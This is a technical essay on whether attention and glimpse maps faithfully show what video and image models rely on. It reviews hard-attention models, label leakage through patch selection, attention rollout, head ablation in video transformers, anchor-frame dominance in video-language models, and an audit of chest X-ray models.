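Masking tests hide part of a video from a model that normally receives all of it. A hard attention model is built to classify the clip from one or a few chosen regions and discard the rest. A map of the chosen regions might therefore seem guaranteed to be faithful, since the classifier can't use evidence from a region it never receives.

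### How a model learns where to look

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, trained a recurrent network that takes in an image one glimpse at a time:

1. A location network turns the current hidden state into a point in the image.
2. The model draws the actual position at random from a bell curve around that point. (The very first position is completely random.)
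3. It crops a small square patch there and combines the patch with its coordinates.
4. The result updates the hidden state, which sets the next point. After the last glimpse, the hidden state determines the label.

The usual training method fails at the crop because a randomly drawn position, unlike a soft blend, does not change smoothly with the parameters. Mnih and colleagues instead trained the location network with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that needs only the outcome. The reward R is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the reward the model expected. Training moves the location network's parameters in the direction

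(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log p(zₜ)

where zₜ is the position of glimpse t and p(zₜ) is how likely the model was to choose it. Suppose the model expects to be right 60% of the time and aims at the centre, but the glimpse lands slightly to the left. If the label is right, the factor is +0.4 and the aim shifts left. If it is wrong, the factor is −0.6 and the aim shifts right. The rest of the network learns from the known labels in the ordinary way.

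All the glimpses in a run receive the same reward, even a glimpse of an empty corner. So training comes to favor useful positions only over many runs, and a trained model may still take glimpses that add nothing to its answer.

On MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the model received patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Its error rate was 42.85% with one random patch, 6.27% with two patches and 1.29% with six. A simple network that received the whole image had an error rate of 1.35%. Six patches cover at most 49% of an image, so at least half of the pixels did not affect the model's label.

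The restriction was looser on larger images, where each glimpse also included lower-resolution patches, each twice as wide as the one before. On images 100 pixels wide, cluttered with fragments of other digits, the model had a lower error than a convolutional network of similar size (10.83% against 16.51%). But the widest patch was 96 pixels across, so a single glimpse could contain a blurred copy of almost the whole image. A map that marked only the sharp centre of each glimpse would omit the blurred area that the model also received.

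### A search for better locations during training

Many hard attention models process the whole image, at full or reduced size, before they choose a location, which *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) describes as a way to make learning easier. Ranzato (2014), in *On Learning Where To Look*, used a reduced copy in this way and replaced reinforcement learning with a search. A small network classifies the reduced copy and predicts where to crop a patch at full resolution. For each training image, the program then tries a grid of positions around the prediction, for example nine positions two pixels apart, and picks the one with the lowest value of

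−log p(correct label) + (λ/2) × (distance from the predicted position)²

Training moves the prediction towards that position and also teaches the model to give the correct label more probability there.

Ranzato also had the program find the position where the model was most confident in a wrong label, and trained the model to give the right label from that position too. This made the model considerably more accurate on handwritten digits.

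Like the soccer search, this search uses the known label to find a location that produces the right answer. Training then uses the result to update both how the model chooses locations and how it recognizes what is there, and it succeeds if accuracy improves on new images. Sharma and colleagues were diagnosing an existing classifier, so they had to freeze everything except the location weights. If the recognition had also changed, they could not have attributed the corrected label to the new glimpses.

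On video, training on the most misleading position could strengthen the background bias. In the soccer clip, that position might be a white line, and the model would learn to give the correct label, "soccer juggling", from the line. The digit images had no informative background, so this problem could not arise there.

Ranzato's model also lets the classifier use more than its glimpses. It combines the predictions from the glimpses with the prediction from the reduced copy, so every part of the image can still affect the final label.

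### Classifying photographs from six patches

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, built a stricter model for ImageNet photographs. Its classifier works on patches 77 pixels wide, taken from 361 possible positions in an image 224 pixels wide. An attention network picks the positions one after another, and the model averages the patches' class scores to get the label. Early in training, right answers are too rare for reinforcement learning to work well, so Elsayed and colleagues first taught the attention network to rank patches by how strongly the classifier responded to them.

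They measured the model's accuracy from its glimpses alone. The best version took its patches from sharper photographs and passed them to a more powerful classifier. It correctly labeled 75.03% of the photographs from six patches covering 29.47% of the image. Six patches that didn't overlap would have covered about 70%, so the chosen ones must overlap heavily and share much of their evidence.

In a second test, they blacked out the patches Saccader chose and gave the rest of each image to a separate classifier, a ResNet that normally receives whole images. The ResNet's accuracy fell more than when they hid patches chosen at random, by edge detection or by an earlier hard attention model. The patches Saccader chose therefore contain evidence that another classifier also relies on, but the test doesn't show how much Saccader itself relied on any one of them.

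That would be easy to test, because the label comes from a plain average. A researcher could leave one patch out and average the other five, without filling a gap with grey or blurred pixels. Each patch contributes exactly one sixth of its score. Suppose one patch favours "tennis" over "soccer" by 6 points and the other five favour "soccer" by 1 point each. The average favours "tennis" by 0.17 points because of that one patch, but the map shows six identical boxes.

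### When the choice gives away the answer

Saccader's attention network has access to the whole image, and Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its choice of patches hard to interpret. In some models, the choice itself can reveal the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined L2X, in which a selector network receives the whole image and passes a few pixels to a predictor network trained alongside it. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96% accuracy with a single pixel per image, although the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The selector had classified the digit itself, and the predictor had learned to decode the answer from the pixel's position.

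Jethani and colleagues prove that this can be the best solution. The optimum selects at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises each selected feature. UCF-11 has eleven labels and the soccer model's grid has 49 cells, so a hard attention version could in principle signal the label by choosing one particular patch of grass. The map would correctly show the only patch the classifier received, but it would be misleading because the label would be signalled by which patch was chosen, not by what the patch contained.

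Joint training can also produce maps that leave out features that only determine which other features matter. For example, a model might look at a swimmer's arms if there is water in the frame and at a player's racket if there isn't. The water never appears on the map, but the model relies on it, because removing the water would change what the classifier receives.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls selections that encode the label in this way "faithful, but functionally useless". It tests text classifiers by training another model to predict their decisions from the pattern of selected words, without the words themselves. For every classifier tested, the pattern predicted the decision better than a baseline did. An equivalent test for video would predict the label from the coordinates of the glimpses. Some success would be expected even without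 such encoding, since diving boards, for example, tend to be high in the frame.

EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, checks whether the choice of features itself reveals the label. It uses a separate classifier, trained on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, so which features are hidden is unrelated to the label. If the original predictor is accurate on the selected features and this classifier is not, the predictor was probably inferring the label from which features were selected.

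Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example with two features, pictured here as two lamps. A predictor must predict how many are on. A selector shows it the first lamp if both are on, the second if exactly one is on, and nothing if both are off. The predictor is always right, although it never receives more than one lamp.

They prove that a selection leaks nothing exactly when its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. One way to guarantee this is to reveal features step by step, base each choice only on the features already visible, and never hide a revealed one. Saccader does not meet this condition, but the digit model of Mnih and colleagues does when its patches have a single resolution, because each position after the first depends only on earlier glimpses.

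Hard attention therefore guarantees that pixels outside the chosen regions can't supply features to the classifying part, unless a reduced copy or another route brings them in. Those pixels can still affect the answer by affecting which regions are chosen, unless that choice depends only on earlier glimpses. The guarantee also doesn't show that every chosen region mattered or why the model chose it.

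### Separating the glimpses from the recognition

When a glimpse-based model makes a mistake, its glimpses may not have included the evidence, or its later layers may have processed it incorrectly. *Pre-training Attention Mechanisms* (Lindsey, 2017) used a "tester network" to separate these two causes. Lindsey ran images through a trained model and stored its ten glimpses of each, along with the numbers that set their position and size. He then trained a separate LSTM, with no attention mechanism, to classify the digits from this stored data. The table shows the tester's accuracy on glimpses from models with different training.

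| Training of the original model | Small digit in a large image (%) | Ordinary digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the image | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| Classifying the digit | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Reconstructing, then classifying | 98.6 | 97.4 |

Total training was the same within each column, so the combination improved the glimpses as well as recognition. Lindsey's model used a form of soft attention, but the method would work equally well with hard glimpses.

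The tester is a new network that classifies the same glimpses, whereas the soccer experiment changed the glimpses and kept the original recognition layers. If a tester trained on the soccer model's glimpses of other clips labelled the misclassified clip "soccer juggling", the original glimpses would have contained enough evidence, and the error would have come from the soccer model's later layers.

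A good tester score shows what a network can learn from the glimpses, which may be more than the original model used. The tester could also learn a code like L2X's, because it receives the positions and trains on the model's choices.

### Glimpse-based models in 2025 and 2026

Hard attention now works on a much larger scale. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaptiveNN, which learns where to look by reinforcement learning. On ImageNet, it matched the 81.6% accuracy of a standard transformer with less than a fifth of the computation.

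Much of the evidence that AdaptiveNN's glimpses are interpretable concerns how plausible they look. On chest X-rays, they fell on areas that radiologists had marked as signs of pneumonia, and people who tried to tell them from human gaze were right 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Choosing positions at random or by other rules lowered accuracy, which is more relevant because it shows that the positions matter on average. But AdaptiveNN starts with features from a reduced copy of the whole image and builds on them with later glimpses, so a map of the glimpses omits part of what the label depends on.

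*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) blocks that route. The first stage of its model, iFAM, receives the whole image and selects patches. The second stage classifies from those patches alone, because every layer zeroes attention to and from all other patches.

They tested models on composite images of 200 bird species, in which each bird appears on a misleading background taken from another picture. With masks from a system trained on outlines of birds, accuracy was 88.8% when the mask hid the background before the network processed the image, and 74.8% when it was applied to the finished features. iFAM, which finds the birds without training on outlines, reached 86.1%, and replacing its all-or-nothing mask with soft weights lowered this only to 85.7%. In this test, applying the mask early mattered far more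 than making it all-or-nothing, though the soft weights were already close to 0 or 1.

iFAM also divides the selected area into parts that a user can switch off. In a task with cats and dogs, one of eight parts consistently covered indoor furnishings, probably because most cats in the training photographs were indoors. Removing it raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part either lowered accuracy or made no difference, so even a strictly enforced map can include regions that don't matter.

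*Attend Before Attention* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoGaze, a small network that picks patches from each video frame before a transformer processes them. In 4K video at 30 frames per second, about 1% of the patches are enough. AutoGaze let a video-language model process a thousand 4K frames, and the model's score on questions about fine details in long videos rose from 42.5% to 52.6%.

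AutoGaze learns to pick patches from which another network can reconstruct the video, whatever the question. This training doesn't reward it for signaling the answer through its choice of patches, but its map mostly shows where something moved or changed. The lines of a soccer field might be bright in the first frame and dark in all later ones, even if the answer depended on them throughout. A dark region is also weak evidence that the model lacked information about it, because the chosen patches are meant to be enough to reconstruct the rest.

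The model itself still needs to be tested. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports such a test for a model that answers questions about images and has a component for finding the relevant regions. Masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%, so the attended regions clearly mattered on average. The questions come from V* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, so a random mask would usually miss the evidence. The gap might be smaller for an action that fills the frame.

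## Attention in video transformers and video-language models

The soccer classifier produced one attention map per frame and used the map's weights directly to compute the average passed to later layers. A video transformer produces hundreds of maps for the same clip, and most of them show how parts of the video exchange information rather than what reaches the classifier.

### From one map to hundreds

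A video transformer cuts the frames into small patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In self-attention, every token gathers information from the others. The model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that pair. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, write this step as

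softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each query. The mask M can block a connection by setting its score to minus infinity.

This is the same kind of weighted average as the glimpse in the soccer model, but every token now has its own set of weights. Each layer has several units called heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel using different parameters. The layer adds the heads' output to the old token, so information can also reach later layers without going through attention. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

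In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four video transformers, each with 384 heads (24 layers of 16). One of them, V-JEPA, divides each moment of the video into a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, so its heads compute more than 75,000 sets of attention weights for that moment alone. Anyone who shows a single attention map for such a model has therefore chosen a layer, a head or an average of heads, and a token whose weights to draw.

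A video-language model passes video tokens, followed by the words of a question, to a language model. Its heatmaps usually show the attention weights from the question or answer tokens to the video tokens.

### Attention rollout

Each layer mixes the tokens further, so a bright patch in a late map may carry evidence from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to trace the weights back to the original patches. It averages the heads in each layer, accounts for the part of each token that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the resulting tables of weights across the layers.

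Suppose a frame has two patches, one with a player's legs and one with a boundary line. In the last layer, the model puts 0.9 of its attention on the legs and 0.1 on the line. In the layer below, the legs token attends 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the line, while the line token attends 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the legs. Rollout gives the legs 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 and the line 0.44. With another identical layer underneath, the legs get 0.42 and the line 0.58, so the map is brighter on the line.

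If the last layer had instead put 0.9 on the line, the legs would get 0.24 after one step and 0.30 after two. The two opposite maps are already similar, and after ten such layers both would give the legs 0.33. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, call this over-smoothing. Rollout also ignores the contents of the value vectors and what the MLPs do with them.

Su and Luo compared rollout with other methods on a transformer that classifies photographs. They removed the 196 patches of each photograph one by one, once from least to most important according to the map and once in the opposite order. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, so it resembles the deletion score. Their own method, BiCAM, multiplies each attention weight by the estimated effect of the token's value on the class score. It keeps negative products and sums over the last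 two thirds of the layers, so the resulting map shows contributions.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two or more kinds of object | COCO, two or more kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM (attention with gradients) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout performs worst relative to the other methods on photographs with several kinds of object. It produces the same map for every label, whereas the other methods can produce different maps for an elephant and a zebra in the same photograph.

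BiCAM's settings favour plausible maps slightly over faithful ones. Su and Luo kept the last eight layers, although using all twelve raised faithfulness on VOC from 0.463 to 0.475. Using all twelve also reduced overlap with human-marked objects from 0.37 to 0.28.

### Removing heads from a video transformer

Yang and colleagues measured how much each attention head matters in V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2. In each of 3,000 trials per model, they removed a random quarter of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many videos. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's output and recorded how much accuracy fell on ten kinds of action, such as folding and pouring. A head's importance is the average fall over the trials in which it was removed.

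The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after they removed the top or bottom quarter of this ranking. The second task was to recognise nine activities with musical instruments.

| Model | Top quarter removed: actions | Top quarter removed: instruments | Bottom quarter removed: actions | Bottom quarter removed: instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | +3.9 | +0.8 |
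| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | +12.9 | 0.0 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | +6.1 | −5.2 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | +8.6 | 0.0 |

Some of the gains on actions are probably luck, because the ranking and the final comparison used the same 280 test videos. Even if the true gains are zero, V-JEPA can lose a quarter of its heads without performing worse. A map from one of those heads may highlight exactly the region a person would choose and still show nothing about why the model succeeds.

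How much a V-JEPA head changes the tokens is a poor guide to its importance. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by importance, with 1 as the most important, and compared each head's rank with the change in the tokens immediately after the attention step when that head was removed. The correlation was only −0.05, where a negative value means that more important heads cause larger changes. After the MLP in the same layer, it was −0.21. Ten properties of a head together, including the range of its attention and the size of its output, predicted importance with a correlation of only about 0.28.

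Heads also matter in combination. Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial range lowered its score by 43.6 points, more than removing the quarter that ranked highest individually. Short-range heads mostly connect neighbouring patches, but a chain of them across many layers can carry information a long way. Yang and colleagues slightly changed a token in the centre of the frame and compared a model that had only the short-range half of its heads with one that had only the long-range half. In the deep layers, the change had a stronger effect at the edges of the frame in the short-range model. A head's map that covers a few neighbouring patches therefore doesn't show how far the information travels.

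For many short-range heads, the map also depends little on the particular clip. Yang and colleagues replaced the attention weights of the removed heads with fixed patterns that depend only on the distance and direction between patches. This recovered 56% of the accuracy lost by removing the spatially short-range heads, and 75% for the heads with the shortest range in time. If a head works almost as well with the same weights for every video, we can't use its map to explain what was special about one of them.

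Yang and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so their results show which heads supply useful information, not which heads an existing classifier relies on. To interpret one head's map for one answer, a researcher would have to keep the classifier frozen and remove that head, first alone and then together with others that might supply the same information.

### Most of the attention on one fixed frame

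In some video-language models, which frame gets the most attention hardly depends on the video. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, added up the attention from the words of a question to each of eight sampled frames. They call the frame with the most attention the anchor frame. It was nearly always at the same early position in Video-LLaVA and at the same late position in LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

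They then replaced the anchor frame with a black image before the model processed the video. Most of the attention still went to the same position, and the result was similar with 16 frames. A heatmap over time would have shown a black frame as the main evidence for the answer.

Other models showed weaker versions of this pattern. InternVL3.5 attended more to frames near the beginning and end of the clip. Qwen2.5-VL, which groups frames in pairs, attended more to the last pair and the first pair that was not black, so its attention did respond to the content.

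Liu and colleagues tested whether the anchor frame helps LLaVA-NeXT-Video. They let the model process all the frames normally, then blocked attention to one of them in nearly all layers of its language model. On VideoHallucer, a benchmark that pairs questions about what a video shows with questions about things it does not show, accuracy rose from 27.12% with normal attention to 29.29% when they blocked the anchor frame. Blocking a random frame lowered it to 26.61%, and blocking frame 4, which was not the anchor, lowered it to 25.30%.

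Some of the model's answers did depend on the anchor frame, since accuracy would have stayed the same if blocking the frame had changed none of them. Accuracy rose because more answers improved than got worse. Blocking a frame also passes its share of attention to the other frames and the text, which may explain the improvement. The differences are small and come from one model, but they count against treating the brightest frame as the best evidence for the answer.

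### Correcting the attention of a frozen model

Liu and colleagues used this finding to correct the attention of existing models without changing any parameters. Whenever the model is about to produce a word, their method adjusts the scores in the middle and late layers:

1. Average the raw attention scores of the tokens in each frame.
2. Measure how far each frame's average lies below the highest one, and divide by the largest of these gaps. The result, g, is 0 for the top frame and 1 for the bottom frame.
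3. Replace the score z of every video token with z + (α + βg)|z|.
4. Apply the softmax as usual.

The α term raises the scores of all video tokens, and the β term raises those of the neglected frames further. Suppose three frames have one token each, with scores of −1, −2 and −3, and a single text token has a score of 0. The frames receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the video's attention. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the scores become −0.5, −0.6 and −0.3, and the shares become 32%, 29% and 39%. The video's share of all attention also rises, from 36% to 65%.

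The rule can make attention less even. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, for example, it would raise the top frame's share from 0.67 to 0.71. On average, though, it spread attention more evenly in Video-LLaVA, as the next table shows for two parts of VideoHallucer.

| Correction | Anchor frame's share of the video's attention | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 21.26 |
| Extra rise for neglected frames only | 0.490 | 28.59 |
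| Equal rise for all frames only | 0.558 | 37.59 |
| Both | 0.195 | 43.22 |

The equal rise in attention for all frames improved accuracy by 16 points, even though it left attention less balanced between frames. The extra rise for neglected frames improved accuracy by less than half as much. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the video more attention relative to the text, although Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to a better balance between frames.

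Across four main models, the correction raised accuracy by 3.7 to 10.3 points on EventHallusion, a test of whether models report events that did not happen, and by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a general benchmark. But on one part of EventHallusion, it lowered Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 58.03% to 46.63%. On VideoHallucer with LLaVA-NeXT-Video, it scored 32.40%, below the 34.51% of a method that compares the model's answers on clean and distorted video. For the Qwen models, Liu and colleagues report only the VideoHallucer questions about things that are not in the video, and a model could improve on those by answering "no" more often.

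Like the soccer experiment, this one keeps a trained model frozen and changes only its attention, but it supports a more general conclusion:

| | Soccer experiment | Correction by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the attention changes | A separate search for one clip | One rule for all clips |
| The right answer | Supplied to the search | Not supplied |
| Evidence of success | One corrected clip | Accuracy on three benchmarks |

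The correction has no access to the answer, so it can't steer each clip towards the right label. Its success is therefore good evidence that the original distribution of attention caused some of the mistakes, although the benchmark may have had some influence on the result, because Liu and colleagues compared values of α and β on VideoHallucer itself. This evidence does not show which frame caused any particular mistake. In one example, the correction spread attention more evenly over a clip and changed a wrong "yes" to a right "no", but several frames gained attention at once, so the change can't be traced to any one of them.

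### Where attention and dependence agree

Blocking attention can greatly reduce accuracy when the blocked connections carry necessary information. Kim and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-NeXT on video and prevented the tokens of each frame from attending to earlier frames in the first half of the layers. They used only questions the model had answered correctly without the block, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell by 18 to 24 points on three tasks with two options, where random guessing would have lowered it by 50, and by 45 and 61 points on two tasks with four options, where guessing would have lowered it by 75. In one open-ended answer, the block changed the described motion of a purple sphere from rightward to leftward.

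The same study shows that a test can easily miss such dependence. When Kim and colleagues blocked only a few layers, information still passed through the part of each token that skips attention, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. The model kept its accuracy when they removed 58% of its attention connections but preserved the important routes.

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found a case where a model's total attention on a video fell along with its dependence on the video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either a neutral question, such as what was happening in the video, or a biased one that suggested an answer. One biased question asked for the last action and listed the steps of cooking an omelette in their usual order, ending with "serve". In the layer with the most attention on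 the video, the share of attention on the video fell from 70.6% with neutral questions to 35.2% with biased ones.

To measure the model's dependence on the video, they replaced the real video with a blank one and used the KL divergence to compare the model's next-word probabilities in the two cases. They repeated the test with random noise instead of a blank video.

| Prompt | Attention on the video at the first word of the answer (%) | Difference between real and blank video | Difference between real video and noise |
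|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 24.6 | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| Weak suggestion | 21.6 | 2.06 | not reported |
| Strong suggestion | 20.1 | 2.24 | not reported |
| Assertive | 11.8 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Attention did not change in proportion to dependence on the video. From the neutral prompt to the assertive one, attention roughly halved while dependence fell about ninefold. With a weak suggestion, attention fell by only an eighth while dependence halved, and dependence was slightly higher with the strong suggestion than with the weak one.

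This supports using the total attention on the video as a rough warning sign in this model, but it does not show that the brightest region was the one that mattered. Sethuraman and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the attention, so the prompt may have lowered both separately. For that reason, they describe the attention measurements as correlational.

Attention weights are more conclusive when the architecture forces them to be exactly zero. Sethuraman and colleagues found that the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL groups frames in pairs and allows no attention between pairs. They drew a coloured line that continued from one pair to the next and asked the model which region it led to. The model failed at every line width they tried, even ten pixels, but it could follow a line between two separately processed areas within a pair. Because the language model connects the pairs later,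 the zeros alone would not have shown that the model could not follow the line.

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *APPO*, tested whether a model attends to different frames when it answers correctly than when it answers incorrectly. They had the model answer the same question about a video several times and compared the frames that received the most attention. In about 20% of cases, these frames were the same for right and wrong answers. In the rest the frames differed, by up to three seconds in 23.5% of cases and by more than 15 seconds in 12.8%. Du and colleagues conclude that attention can usually identify the important frames. However, the frames might also differ between two right answers to the same question, and the comparison has no baseline for this.

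They built this idea into a training method. The model produces eight answers to each question, and the method finds the frames that received the most attention in the correct ones. During training, it then gives more weight to the words in all eight answers that attend most to those frames. On SEED-Bench-R1, a benchmark of everyday tasks, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 37.2% accuracy, compared with 35.3% with DAPO, the strongest of the usual training methods they tried. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5%, compared with 50.0% with DAPO.

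Du and colleagues compared three ways to choose the frames, and their results make the link between attention and correct answers look weaker. The best version used all the frames the model had attended to when it answered correctly. When they kept only the frames where attention distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, the larger model averaged 49.4%, slightly below DAPO. If attention reliably identified the frames that lead to correct answers, this stricter choice should have worked at least as well as the best version.

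### An audit of medical image models

A stricter test is whether hiding high-attention regions changes the answer more than hiding low-attention ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran this test in *Attention Without Grounding* on vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They covered up to 256 patches with grey, one at a time, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell each time, and compared these drops with the attention map.

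In the medical model MedGemma, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less (a correlation of −0.098). The correlations were also negative for two retrained versions (−0.050 and −0.168) and for Qwen3-VL, a general model (−0.117). LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any reliance on the image for its attention to reflect. No model whose attention could be measured both used the image and attended mainly to the patches that mattered.

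The size and sign of the correlation depended on the images. On a second dataset, the correlations for the three versions of MedGemma were between 0.053 and 0.061. These are still close to zero, so it is safer to conclude that attention was a poor guide to the important patches than that it reliably pointed away from them.

Other methods of drawing maps did not solve the problem. Only 0.3% of rollout maps had their brightest point inside the area that radiologists had outlined, about the same share as for shuffled maps. Rollout also correlated negatively with the effects of hiding patches in all three versions of MedGemma.

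The audit included two ordinary X-ray classifiers to check that the tests could detect a good map. Their maps, which combine the classifiers' features with gradients, matched the radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. One classifier's maps also beat a random ranking on the insertion score, while the effects in the vision-language models were all small.

This contrast is less clear than it sounds. One classifier's map had 20.9% of its total brightness inside the outlines, about the same as the 21.4% for the best vision-language map. Its brightest point fell inside them 37.5% of the time, compared with 44% to 51% for MedGemma maps that combined attention with gradients. The classifiers' maps were also tested with outlines and insertion, not with the patch-by-patch comparison that gave the negative correlations. The strongest evidence against the vision-language maps is therefore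 that they fail to match the effects of hiding patches, which does not depend on the classifiers.

### Testing the evidence that a model cites

Some recent video-language models output their evidence as words and numbers instead of a heatmap. Each step of the answer lists an object, a time and a box in the frame, so a person can check whether the object is there. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested whether the answers of small models trained this way depend on the cited boxes.

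They ran the model once to collect its boxes, then blacked out those boxes and ran it again. In a third run, they blacked out boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames. The "cite gap" is the difference between the two masked runs in the share of correct answers that became wrong.

The same trained model had a cite gap of 8.9 percentage points on CLEVRER, which contains computer-generated videos of colliding objects, and 0.3 points on NExT-QA, which contains videos of everyday life. Across five models, hiding the cited boxes made 9.7% of the correct answers on CLEVRER wrong, compared with 4.5% for random boxes. On NExT-QA, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%.

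This difference was not visible in the boxes themselves. They matched the known positions of the objects on CLEVRER and the output of an object detector on NExT-QA. A person who checked them would have found the right ball or the right dog in both cases, so the citations are plausible but not necessarily faithful.

The gap on NExT-QA was small because a typical answer cited an object in two of the 16 frames, but the object was visible in 14, so the model could still use the other 12 frames that showed it. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid the named objects in every frame where the detector found them, 10.2% of the correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they hid boxes of the same size elsewhere. The answers therefore depended on the named objects, but hardly at all on the two cited frames.
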